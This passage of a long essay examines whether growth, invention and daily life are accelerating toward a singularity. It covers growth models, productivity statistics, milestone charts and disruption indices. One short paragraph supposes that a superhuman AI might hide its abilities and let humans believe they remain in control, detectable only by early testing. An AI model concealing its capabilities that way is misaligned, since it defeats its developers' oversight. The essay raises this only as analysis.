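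Without such a theory, people can easily choose the wrong marker. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do almost nothing else. A rule that the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 as an early signal of recession has worked better. It signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest point in the previous year. The rule would have identified most past American recessions within a few months of their start, but it also signalled one in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed.

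The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, became an informal marker for AI progress. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, cites Yudkowsky's remark that for decades people named it more often than any other problem as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic proved it with the company's AI, Claude. The next day, the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof as correct. Bauschard took this and other results from the same week as signs that the singularity had begun, while Altman said about a week later that it was only about to begin. People had never agreed what to conclude if the hypothesis was proved this way. The proof is strong evidence of machines' mathematical ability, but it doesn't establish whether they surpass people in everything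 else or whether AI is accelerating its own development.

Klainerman offers a marker closer to the mechanism, a system that keeps improving itself with only computing resources, power and data, and without continuing human intervention. He cites AlphaEvolve, which has improved algorithms used to train its own underlying model, but thinks it falls far short of this standard. His test would work for a fully autonomous intelligence explosion but could miss one in which a few people still approved each step while machines did nearly all the work.

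Numerical markers would be better still, but the right numbers are scarce. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI had measured 3.1 workdays of AI agents' running time for every human workday in its research organisation. Li and colleagues caution that this is not an estimate of effective research labour, because the company still depended on human direction and had also gained computing power. CSET calls for such indicators to be collected more systematically, and Chan and colleagues say that gaining greater visibility into automated AI research is among the most urgent tasks for governments. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests that use economic statistics, and Vinge listed signs of his own.

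### Whether they cannot or only may not

The claim that people cannot recognise the threshold is right in one fairly narrow case, where the threshold is a point of no return and the outcome depends on choices that nobody has made yet. Even Danto's chronicler couldn't identify that threshold at the time. If the threshold is a change in the growth law, people can recognise it, but they may need many months of data unless they can see directly that machines have taken over the research.

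People may not recognise Vinge's threshold, the creation of a superhuman mind, as they live through it, but they could. Secrecy, vague definitions and habit could all delay recognition, but people can address each of them. Even if people couldn't understand such a mind, as Vinge believed, they could still recognise it by its results, just as a chess player who can't follow Deep Blue's moves still knows that she has lost.

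A superhuman mind that wanted to stay hidden would be harder to recognise. Vinge imagined that such minds might let unenhanced humans keep the appearance of being masters. If the minds did this well enough, those humans could not tell. The developers might have had a chance to notice earlier, while the machine was still too weak to deceive them reliably, but only if they were already testing for it.

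## Whether economic growth has accelerated

Growth in world output has accelerated enormously over the last ten thousand years, and people who expect a singularity on economic grounds usually start from this record. Doubters usually start from the last 150 years, over which output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly steady rate. Technical progress in that period was fastest in the middle of the twentieth century.

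### The last ten thousand years

The economic historian Angus Maddison compiled the best-known estimates of past world output.

| Period | Growth of world output per year |
|---|---|
| AD 1–1000 | 0.01% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.15% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.82% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.90% |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05% |

Output would take about 460 years to double at the growth rate of the years 1000 to 1500, but less than 15 years at the rate of 1950 to 1973.

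The standard explanation for this pattern is the feedback between people and ideas described earlier, which Michael Kremer set out mathematically in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Suppose a population of *N* people with technology *A* produces *AN*^α, where α is below 1 because the land is fixed and each extra person adds less. Population grows until output per person falls to the minimum that people need to live. At that point *N* grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as *A*. Now suppose each person is equally likely to invent something however many others there are, so that technology grows at a rate *gN*. Population then grows at the rate

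*gN*/(1 − α)

A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast. This is the hyperbolic law with ε = 1, which is almost exactly what von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted in 1960 without a theory of invention.

Kremer found that world population grew faster as it got larger for most of the last million years. He also tested the idea with a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut the Old World off from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and nearly five people per square kilometre, compared with about 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. Tasmania's technology was simpler than Australia's, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions make a small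 sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals, but this evidence doesn't depend on guesses about the world's population in 5000 BC.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, used world output since 10,000 BC to fit a model in which random shocks continually push growth up or down. A plague or a lucky run of inventions can therefore shift the whole later path, and the model gives a range of futures instead of one curve. Roodman estimates ε at about 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the last. Starting from 2019 output, the median date for the blow-up is 2047.

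Roodman called this implausible and didn't mean it as a forecast. When he let production use up natural resources, the infinities disappeared, and an explosion could turn into a collapse. He concluded that the world economy tends in the long run towards instability rather than the steady growth that industrial countries have had for about a century. The model also fits that steady growth poorly, which is a serious problem for forecasting.

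### One curve or a few jumps

Robin Hanson thought history looked more like a series of exponentials. In a 2000 paper, and later in *IEEE Spectrum*, he divided the past into growth modes, each with a roughly constant doubling time: about 250,000 years for hunters, about 1,000 for farmers and about 15 for industrial economies. The economy jumped from one mode to the next. If another jump made growth 60 to 250 times faster, as the earlier ones did, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

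A sequence of growth modes has no date at which growth becomes infinite, and two jumps provide little evidence about the size or timing of a third. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson also suggested how growth could jump without any change in human intelligence. He argued that people's impatience to consume limits investment in the familiar slow mode, while only the world's wealth limits it in a fast one. He thought past trends pointed to a switch in about 150 more years.

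It is hard to tell smooth hyperbolic growth from a few jumps, because the ancient figures are so poor. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made this objection in 2020 in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Many of the early population figures that Kremer and others used are little better than guesses. Published estimates collected by the US Census Bureau range from 5 to 20 million people for 5000 BC, from 170 to 400 million for AD 1, and from 425 to 540 million for 1500.

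| If the population in AD 1 was | Growth per year, 5000 BC to AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.04% to 0.07% | 0.06% to 0.08% |
| 400 million | 0.06% to 0.09% | 0.00% to 0.02% |

Growth probably accelerated if the low estimate for AD 1 is right, but it slowed down sharply if the high one is, so a curve that uses only one of these estimates can't settle the question.

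Ancient output figures are worse, because nobody recorded output and historians mostly infer it from population. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy. But it uses DeLong's estimates, which rely heavily on population for early incomes, so the finding doesn't independently support Kremer's theory.

Roodman replied to Garfinkel that the important question is whether ε is above zero, not whether it equals 1, since any positive value gives a blow-up if projected forward. That is correct, but it doesn't help much with the poor data, because fitting a single curve through a few jumps would also produce a positive ε. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the dispute in *A note on historical economic growth* and judged that the past is a reasonable but ambiguous fit with a pattern of acceleration.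 This seems about right. Growth was much faster after 1800 than before it, and almost certainly faster among farmers than among hunters. Nobody knows whether the growth rate climbed steadily in between, and only a steady climb would give a date for the singularity.

### The last 150 years

Records since the late nineteenth century are much better. Economists usually look at the leading economies, because a poorer country can grow very fast by adopting technology already invented elsewhere. In Maddison's figures, output per person in the United States rose from about $2,400 in 1870 to about $31,000 in 2008, in 1990 dollars. That is 1.8 percent a year, or a doubling every 38 years.

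If output per person had accelerated with Roodman's exponent of 0.55 after a first doubling of 38 years, the second doubling would have taken 26 years and the third 18. The curve would have reached infinity in about 1990.

Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon divided this record into periods in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). The last column below is total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, which is economists' usual measure of technical progress.

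| Period | Output per person | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.84% a year | 1.79% | 0.46% (from 1890) |
| 1920–1970 | 2.41% | 2.82% | 1.89% |
| 1970–2014 | 1.77% | 1.62% | 0.65% |

Output per person was the steadiest of these measures, partly because working hours offset the changes in productivity. Between 1920 and 1970 people took some of their gains as shorter hours. After 1970 more women took paid jobs, which raised output per person even though output per hour was growing more slowly. Technical progress was clearly faster between 1920 and 1970 than before or after. At that rate, the output from the same labour and capital would double in 37 years, while at the post-1970 rate it would take 107. The computer age brought a revival, to 1.03 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but Gordon's figure for the following decade is only 0.40 percent.

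None of this looks like acceleration, though growth of 1.8 percent a year still makes each generation much richer than the last.

### Why many people date the end of the trend to about 1960

Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* plots how long the world economy took to double at different dates. For most of history, the doubling times fall along a nearly straight line that reaches zero in the early twenty-first century, but after about 1960 they stop falling. Alexander counted time backwards from 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which is open to the kind of objection Kelly made to Kurzweil's chart, but he found a similar pattern when he plotted doubling times against the size of the economy. Maddison's figures also show a slowdown, with world output doubling every 14 or 15 years between 1950 and 1973 and every 23 years after that.

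The usual explanation is that falling birth rates broke Kremer's feedback loop between population and technology. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this one change accounts for both the long acceleration in growth and its recent steadiness.

The equation given earlier for AI research shows why, if *A* now stands for technology in general and *E* for the number of people working on new ideas. When *E* grows at a fixed rate *n*, whatever happens to output, the growth rate of *A* settles at

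λ*n*/β

If β is twice λ, for example, and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, technology improves by 2 percent a year. This rate doesn't depend on the size of *A*, so growth no longer speeds up as technology improves. If *E* instead rises with output, as population once did, the feedback loop returns and growth can accelerate. Davidson concludes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that theories of this kind give no reason to expect faster growth after 1880, so the steady growth since then doesn't count against them. They also imply that growth will fade if the number of researchers stops rising, unless machines can do the research.

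Davidson's account is attractive because it needs only one mechanism, but other readings are possible. Hanson's modes would also give steady growth for as long as the industrial mode lasts. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run patterns in history, treats the singularity date as an inflection point, after which development begins a long slowdown. These accounts imply different futures, but in none of them is growth still on course for the old blow-up date.

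One contributor to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* takes Roodman's model seriously but would push its date back for a similar reason. The contributor points out that periods of rapid acceleration tend to cluster together, which the model ignores, so more stagnation is likely after some forty years of relative stagnation. The contributor would add at least 20 to 40 years, which would move the median from 2047 to between 2067 and 2087.

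### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus asked what statistics would look like if information technology were about to set off runaway growth. His model in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) has two inputs, labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and "information capital", which improves quickly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily firms replace one input with another as prices change. If it is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computing by buying so much more of it that it takes a rising share of their costs. If it is below 1, computing's share falls however much computers improve, and slow-growing labour limits economic growth.

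In Nordhaus's main simulation, the elasticity is 1.25 and capital improves by a constant 10 percent a year. Growth still becomes explosive after about 70 years, because the economy increasingly consists of information capital producing more of itself. He defined the singularity as growth of more than 20 percent a year, which the simulated economy reaches when capital's share of income is about 80 percent. He then ran six tests, mostly on American data up to 2014 or 2015.

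1. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour should be above 1. Published estimates included 0.7 and 1.25. Nordhaus's own, for 1948 to 2014, ran from 0.66 to 1.12 depending on his method. He called the result ambiguous.
2. Productivity growth should be rising. Total factor productivity grew by only 1.0 percent a year between 2000 and 2014, well below its mid-century pace, so this test failed.
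3. Capital's share of income should be rising. It passed, with a gain of about half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years.
4. The stock of capital should be growing faster and faster relative to output. It had fallen slowly, because information capital was too small a part of the total to pull it up. This test failed.
5. Information capital should make up a rising share of all capital. It did, mainly because of software and research, although the share of computing equipment had recently fallen. Nordhaus put the singularity more than a century away on this measure.
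6. Productivity should be accelerating in industries that only use information technology. If statisticians underrate the computers that airlines buy, airlines will seem to get more output from the same inputs. Between 1987 and 2014 only the computer and electronics industry itself stood out, at about 8 percent a year. This test failed too.

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. Consumers were spending a slightly smaller share on those goods, which lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He concluded that the singularity "is not near".

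The tests are good evidence against the process Nordhaus modelled, in which cheap computing gradually takes over the economy. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes that this is far from the only economic model of a singularity. Nordhaus kept the elasticity fixed, but a new kind of machine could change it. In his own example, reducing an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and going from one to none removes the limit. Statistics from the years when every aircraft needed a pilot can't show what happens when an aircraft can fly without one. The tests could therefore give years of warning of a gradual economic singularity but almost none of a sudden one.

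Capital's share has kept rising since then. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), pay accounted for 52.7 percent of output in American business outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Everything else made up the remaining 47.3 percent. If capital's share rose from there by half a percentage point a year, it would reach 80 percent in the early 2090s, not far from Nordhaus's date. Automation may not be the main cause, though. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, also links the fall in labour's share to higher markups, the margins that firms charge above their costs.

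### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

American productivity growth has picked up, but only to about its long-run average. Output per hour outside farming rose by 2.2 percent in 2025 and by 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Nonfarm output rose by 2.6 percent over the latter period.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% a year |
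| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Productivity growth was much faster in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020. A month earlier, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) had reported the first estimate of 3.6 percent. The 1.3-point revision was larger than the gap between growth in the slow 2010s and in the years since, so a single quarter can't show that growth has entered a new era. Manufacturing productivity fell in the same quarter.

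AI's contribution to growth has so far come mostly from spending on it. According to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026), AI-related developments could account for about a third of American growth. But a new data centre adds to output when a company builds it, even if it never makes anyone more productive. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small effects on overall productivity so far. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI, although they expect the technology's effects to eventually be large and lasting.

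Other economists disagree about how much AI contributed to the pickup. Feng (2026) reports the views of two of them in *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*, an article for the Chinese news service Yicai. Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, thought AI might have added half a percentage point in total since 2019. He expected productivity to grow about 2.5 percent a year, not the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. In his view, perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, most have barely started, and some are less productive for now because they employ people to work out what to do with it. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD saw no AI miracle. He calculated that total factor productivity had not driven the gains of 2024 and 2025 and was falling in 2026. He said this in July, before the strong third quarter.

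Forecasts differ even more widely. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024 that use the same formula, which multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI would profitably take over 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and cut their costs by 14.4 percent, for a total gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose more generous inputs and got about 0.7 percent a year. Even their figure is far below Nordhaus's 20 percent. The formula could hardly produce such a number, because it counts savings on existing tasks and leaves out any feedback from AI to research.

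### What output statistics miss

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that productivity was growing rapidly and that statisticians had no good way to measure it. His argument has some merit. Statisticians value free services at their price, which is zero, and they may not count a new product until years after it appears. They also struggle to measure how much better this year's phone is than last year's. Nordhaus estimated that the extra photographs people took with their phones were worth about $25 billion a year to them in 2015, beyond what the national accounts recorded.

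But most purchases of information technology don't cause this problem. Businesses made 77 percent of them in 2002, the year Nordhaus examined, and any benefit that statisticians miss there should show up in what those businesses sell. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5 percent of the economy. If statisticians underestimated productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, which Nordhaus thought was surely too much, they would understate growth in the whole economy by 0.25 points. (His paper prints 0.025, apparently by mistake.)

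The omission would have to be several times larger to explain away Gordon's slowdown. Total factor productivity grew 1.24 percentage points a year more slowly after 1970 than in the half-century before, which compounds over 44 years to 72 percent of output. To close that gap, American statisticians would have had to miss nearly $13 trillion of goods and services in 2014, or about $40,000 per person. Even this would only make growth constant, and a still larger omission would be needed for growth to have accelerated.

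Uncounted benefits could hide an acceleration in growth only if economic statistics miss more than they used to. Statistics never captured the full value of indoor plumbing, anaesthetics or antibiotics, and Gordon argued that the uncounted benefits of those earlier inventions were far greater than those of information technology. If he is right, better measurement would make the recent slowdown look worse.

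Free AI services could hide growth from the official accounts, since many people use them without paying. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI was worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. That is about a third of one percent of output, or less than 0.2 percentage points of growth a year since ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. To hide a full percentage point of growth, the uncounted value would have to rise by roughly $900 per American every year, reaching about $4,500 after five years. That is conceivable if free AI replaces doctors, lawyers and tutors. Growth of 20 percent a year would be much harder to overlook, because statisticians would have to miss more than a sixth of the economy in the first year.

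## Whether invention and daily life have sped up

American output per person has grown at a roughly steady rate, but many people who believe change is accelerating are thinking of inventions and everyday experience instead.

### The case for acceleration

The historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration almost eighty years before Vinge's *Omni* column. In a chapter of his autobiography, Standard Ebooks' *A Law of Acceleration (1904)*, he measured progress by coal. He estimated that the useful power from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of that growth came from better engines, which by his estimate got three to four times more power out of each ton by 1900, so the tonnage itself must have doubled only every 14 or 15 years. He found the same rate in ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the sea with 30,000 horsepower, and Adams halved that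 figure for each earlier decade to get 234 horsepower for 1835.

These figures show only exponential growth. To show that the growth rate had risen, Adams needed data on slower doublings in earlier centuries, which he didn't have. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, on the grounds that "theory may assume what it likes". According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), by 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025.

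Steamers are the easiest part of Adams's law to check. Ten more doublings would have given a liner of 2005 about 31 million horsepower. The *United States*, which entered service in 1952, had about 240,000, and the *Queen Mary 2* of 2004 has about 157,000. Passengers had moved to aircraft, so a believer in acceleration could reply that Adams had picked a technology near the end of its growth.

Alvin Toffler made the most popular version of the case in *Future Shock* (1970), a bestseller about the stress of too much change in too short a time. He divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years. People spent roughly 650 of them in caves and had writing for only the last 70 or so, and most goods in daily use dated from the 800th. Toffler traced the speed of travel from camel caravans, at 8 miles an hour, to spacecraft, at 18,000. The speeds are real, but he was comparing transport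 used by ordinary merchants with a vehicle that carried only a few astronauts.

Kurzweil extended the argument to the whole history of life. His milestone charts in *The Singularity Is Near* include the first cells, mammals, *Homo sapiens*, farming, writing, printing, the telephone and the personal computer. The chart that Kelly criticised plots each milestone's age against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink from billions of years to a decade or two.

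### How a milestone chart can create acceleration

In a hypothetical world, exactly one important event happens every decade for thousands of years, so the pace of change never increases. In the year 2000, a historian who remembers recent events in more detail than old ones makes a list of milestones. She picks four events from the period between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, four from the next 2,000 years, four from the 1,000 years after that, and so on.

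| Years before 2000 | Events that happened | Events on her list | Average gap on her list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000–4,000 | 400 | 4 | 1,000 years |
| 4,000–2,000 | 200 | 4 | 500 years |
| 2,000–1,000 | 100 | 4 | 250 years |
| 1,000–500 | 50 | 4 | 125 years |
| 500–250 | 25 | 4 | 62 years |
| 250–125 | 12 or 13 | 4 | 31 years |

The gaps between the events on her list keep halving, and on Kurzweil's axes they form a straight line that points to the year 2000. A historian who made a list the same way in 1900 would get the same line pointing to 1900, so the singularity on such a chart is just the date when someone made the list.

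Old milestones also combine more developments over longer periods than recent ones do. "Agriculture" is one entry, even though people domesticated plants and animals in several parts of the world over thousands of years, but the computer and the personal computer are separate entries. The axes add to the appearance of acceleration, because an event that happened 25 years ago can't be followed by a gap of more than 25 years.

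Kurzweil replied that he hadn't chosen the events himself. He combined fifteen lists from sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend despite disagreements about dates. This answers the suspicion that he picked events to suit his theory. But nearly all the compilers were looking back from the same point in time, the late twentieth century, so they probably shared the same bias.

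Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, had already gathered thirteen such lists for a 2002 paper. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to them and preferred the S-curve, on which the rate of change was past its peak. Kurzweil could answer that single technologies follow S-curves but their successors keep the overall trend going. Modis's own forecast is no more reliable than Kurzweil's, since it uses the same kind of list. Modis also inferred that the universe is about halfway through its life, though a list of milestones is weak evidence for that.

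Over billions of years, the acceleration is very probably real. The fossil record is patchy, but nobody expects to find evidence of cities from millions of years ago. The bias matters most for the last few centuries, because we remember them in the most detail and forecasters need that part of the chart to be accurate.

### Huebner's count of innovations per head

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, used a list of this kind to argue the opposite. He took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology, divided the number in each year by world population, and fitted a modified bell curve. The rate per person peaked in 1873 and fell throughout the twentieth century. Huebner concluded that technology had reached about 85 percent of an economic limit and would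 reach 95 percent in 2038.

The list seems to favour recent events. It has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions, for example. Such a bias would make a decline harder to dismiss. But in 2004 its compilers couldn't yet know which inventions of the 1990s would turn out to matter.

The main problem is that Huebner divided the number of innovations by population. He acknowledged that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew faster. His fitted curve implies that the whole world produced roughly 22 important events a year in 1873, 41 in 1980 and 36 in 2000, so by that count the pace of invention nearly doubled and then levelled off. Dividing by population is appropriate for measuring whether the average person is becoming more inventive, but the world as a whole gets every invention regardless of its population.

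Modis objected in *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005) that people who produce innovations were a declining share of the world's population, because most population growth was in poor countries, where few people had the chance to do research. Huebner had tried to address this objection with American data. Patents to US residents, divided by the US population, peaked in 1916. According to Reason (2005), the rate had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75 percent of its peak by 1999.

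That recovery continued. In 2019 the US Patent Office granted residents about 167,000 patents, or roughly 510 per million people, compared with fewer than 430 per million in 1916, even counting patents granted to foreigners. Huebner's second decline has therefore reversed, but this isn't good evidence of faster invention either, because courts have changed what people can patent and companies now file many patents mainly to use against one another.

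### The rising cost of each gain

Economists have a more careful way to ask whether invention is getting harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate for decades. But by the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which implies that research productivity had fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. Bloom and his colleagues also found that research productivity had declined in medicine, in work on crop yields and within individual firms. They estimated that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years just to keep growth constant.

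This finding shows that improving chips took more research effort, not that progress slowed. Chips improved as quickly as before because companies hired enough extra researchers to make up for the difficulty. The finding counts against accelerating change less directly, because Kurzweil expected better tools to speed up invention. Researchers did get better tools, but the problems got harder faster than the tools improved.

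*Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD, finds considerable agreement on what the data show. There is more dispute about what they mean, partly because Bloom and his colleagues measure progress in percentages. If a crop yields 2 tonnes per hectare and gains 0.1 tonnes every year, its yield grows by 5 percent at first and by 2.5 percent once it reaches 4 tonnes. A fixed team that delivered the same 0.1 tonnes every year would appear to have lost half its productivity, though farmers might value each year's gain equally.

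The main rebuttal, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years. It found that firms were getting more patents from each unit of research over time. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and that link stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth not accounted for by patents declined. A patent is only a rough stand-in for an idea, but if the paper is right, inventors have not become less productive and the cause of the slowdown lies outside research. That would not show that the economy has accelerated.

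### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

Many discoveries add to existing knowledge, and some replace it. Park, Leahey and Funk, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), tried to tell them apart by their citations. Their idea was that after a disruptive paper, later researchers cite it and stop citing the work it was based on. For each paper, they looked at the next five years and counted the later papers that cited it but none of its references (*F*), those that cited both (*B*), and those that cited its references but not the paper itself (*R*). The score, called the CD index, is

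CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the structure of electrons, which also led to a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22 because it made earlier theorems more useful.

Across 25 million papers, the average disruptiveness score fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010 in the physical sciences, and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. Patents showed similar declines between 1980 and 2010. Newspapers around the world reported that science was running out of breakthroughs. But Park and his colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant. The average fell because the number of other papers grew greatly.

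If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Suppose papers with references always average zero, and the database has lost the references of 30 percent of papers from 1945 but only 3 percent of those from 2010. The average score then falls from 0.30 to 0.03, so better record-keeping alone would look like a 90 percent decline in disruptiveness.

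Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that this had happened. They found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1, which a software bug had left off the original study's charts. They checked 100 papers and 100 patents that supposedly had no references, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Without the scores of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. *Nature* published their criticism in August 2026. Their university, VUB, cautioned that the findings don't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking.

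Park and his colleagues replied in the same issue. In a preprint of their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), they point out that the critics' main database contained millions of editorials, obituaries and reviews, and 26 Dr. Seuss books, which naturally have no references. Of the 100 papers the critics sampled, 48 were also in the original study's database, and 45 of those had their references there. When Park and his colleagues applied the critics' statistical correction, a decline of 0.082 remained. They call this large because it is nearly the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131.

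That comparison is less reassuring than they intended. If Nobel-winning papers score only 0.09 above average on a scale two units long, the index isn't a very good way to identify great science. A decline of 0.082 is also far smaller than the falls that made the news. The critics have softened their claim too. Their preprint called the missing references "the hidden drivers" of the decline, while the title in *Nature* says only that such errors "can partially drive" it.

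Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that disruption scores fall simply because research output keeps growing. As reference lists get longer, later papers are more likely to share a reference with any given paper, which pushes its score down. According to The Economist, their reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds more highly disruptive patents since 1980, especially in information technology. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*.

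*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Some of them use the text of patents, or how often new firms displace old ones, rather than citations. The three researchers who wrote the original study helped to write this review, so it isn't an independent assessment. The review also lists exceptions, including AI research, which became more disruptive after 2014. Average disruptiveness probably did fall, but the size of the fall is very uncertain, and an average can't show whether the world gets fewer breakthroughs each year.

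### From 1885 to 1955, and from 1955 to 2025

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) thought that his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, had seen more progress than he had. He lists electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics as advances of her lifetime. For his own, which began in 1956, he lists mainly the information age and the contraceptive pill.

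One reader replied with a list of about a hundred later changes, and said he had agreed with Nordmann until he started writing it. But the list has separate entries for floppy discs, CD-ROMs, DVD-ROMs and Blu-ray discs, so it has the same fault as the milestone charts. A fairer test is to imagine two Americans who each skip seventy years, one from 1885 to 1955 and the other from 1955 to 2025.

| | 1885 | 1955 | 2025 |
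|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Oil or gas lamps; running water is rare | Nearly all homes have electricity; about a quarter lack full plumbing | Nearly all have full plumbing; almost 90 percent have air conditioning |
| New York to Britain | About a week by steamship | About 12 hours by propeller aircraft | About 7 hours by jet |
| Deaths before age one, per 1,000 births | About 160 (Massachusetts) | 26 | Under 6 |
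| Telephones | One for every 360 people | In about 70 percent of homes | 98 percent of adults have a mobile phone |

At home, the first traveller has much more to learn than the second. She knows how to carry water, tend a stove and wash clothes by hand, and in 1955 she finds taps, switches, a refrigerator and probably a television. The second traveller would need little help cooking dinner in a 2025 kitchen, except with the microwave.

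Travel also changed more for the first traveller. She goes from horses and trains to cars and aircraft, and her Atlantic crossing becomes about fourteen times faster. The second traveller's crossing becomes less than twice as fast, and crossing times have hardly improved since jets took over around 1960. He would be more surprised by how many people fly. Airlines carried about 70 million passengers worldwide in 1955 and nearly 5 billion in 2025.

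Medical progress in the earlier and later periods was much closer than Nordmann suggested. He noted that child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent during his grandmother's life. But American infant mortality fell by almost the same percentage again between 1955 and the 2020s. This later fall saved far fewer babies because fewer were dying. Older people gained more in the later period. At 65, an American could expect about 12 more years of life in 1900, 14 in 1955 and nearly 20 in 2024. Nordmann also wrote, wrongly, that deaths from stroke continued almost unabated. The age-adjusted American death rate from stroke had fallen by about three-quarters since 1950.

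The second traveller probably has more to take in about communication. The first finds that voices and pictures now travel through the air, which is astonishing but quick to explain. The second comes from a year when no telephone cable crossed the Atlantic. In 2025 he can use a pocket-sized device to talk by video with someone in Australia, look up almost any fact and have a machine write his letters.

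The choice of country matters as much as the choice of dates. Daily life changed fastest in the United States in the early twentieth century, but for much of humanity it changed fastest within living memory. World life expectancy was about 30 in the 1880s, 49 in 1955 and 73 in 2025, so it rose more after 1955 than between the 1880s and 1955. A farming family in China in 1955 lived more like a family in 1885 than like one in the American suburbs. It got electricity, clean water, vaccines, motor transport and mobile phones after 1955.

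### How fast new technologies spread

Stories about acceleration often cite the speed at which people take up new inventions. American figures partly support them.

| Technology | Early share | Later share | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
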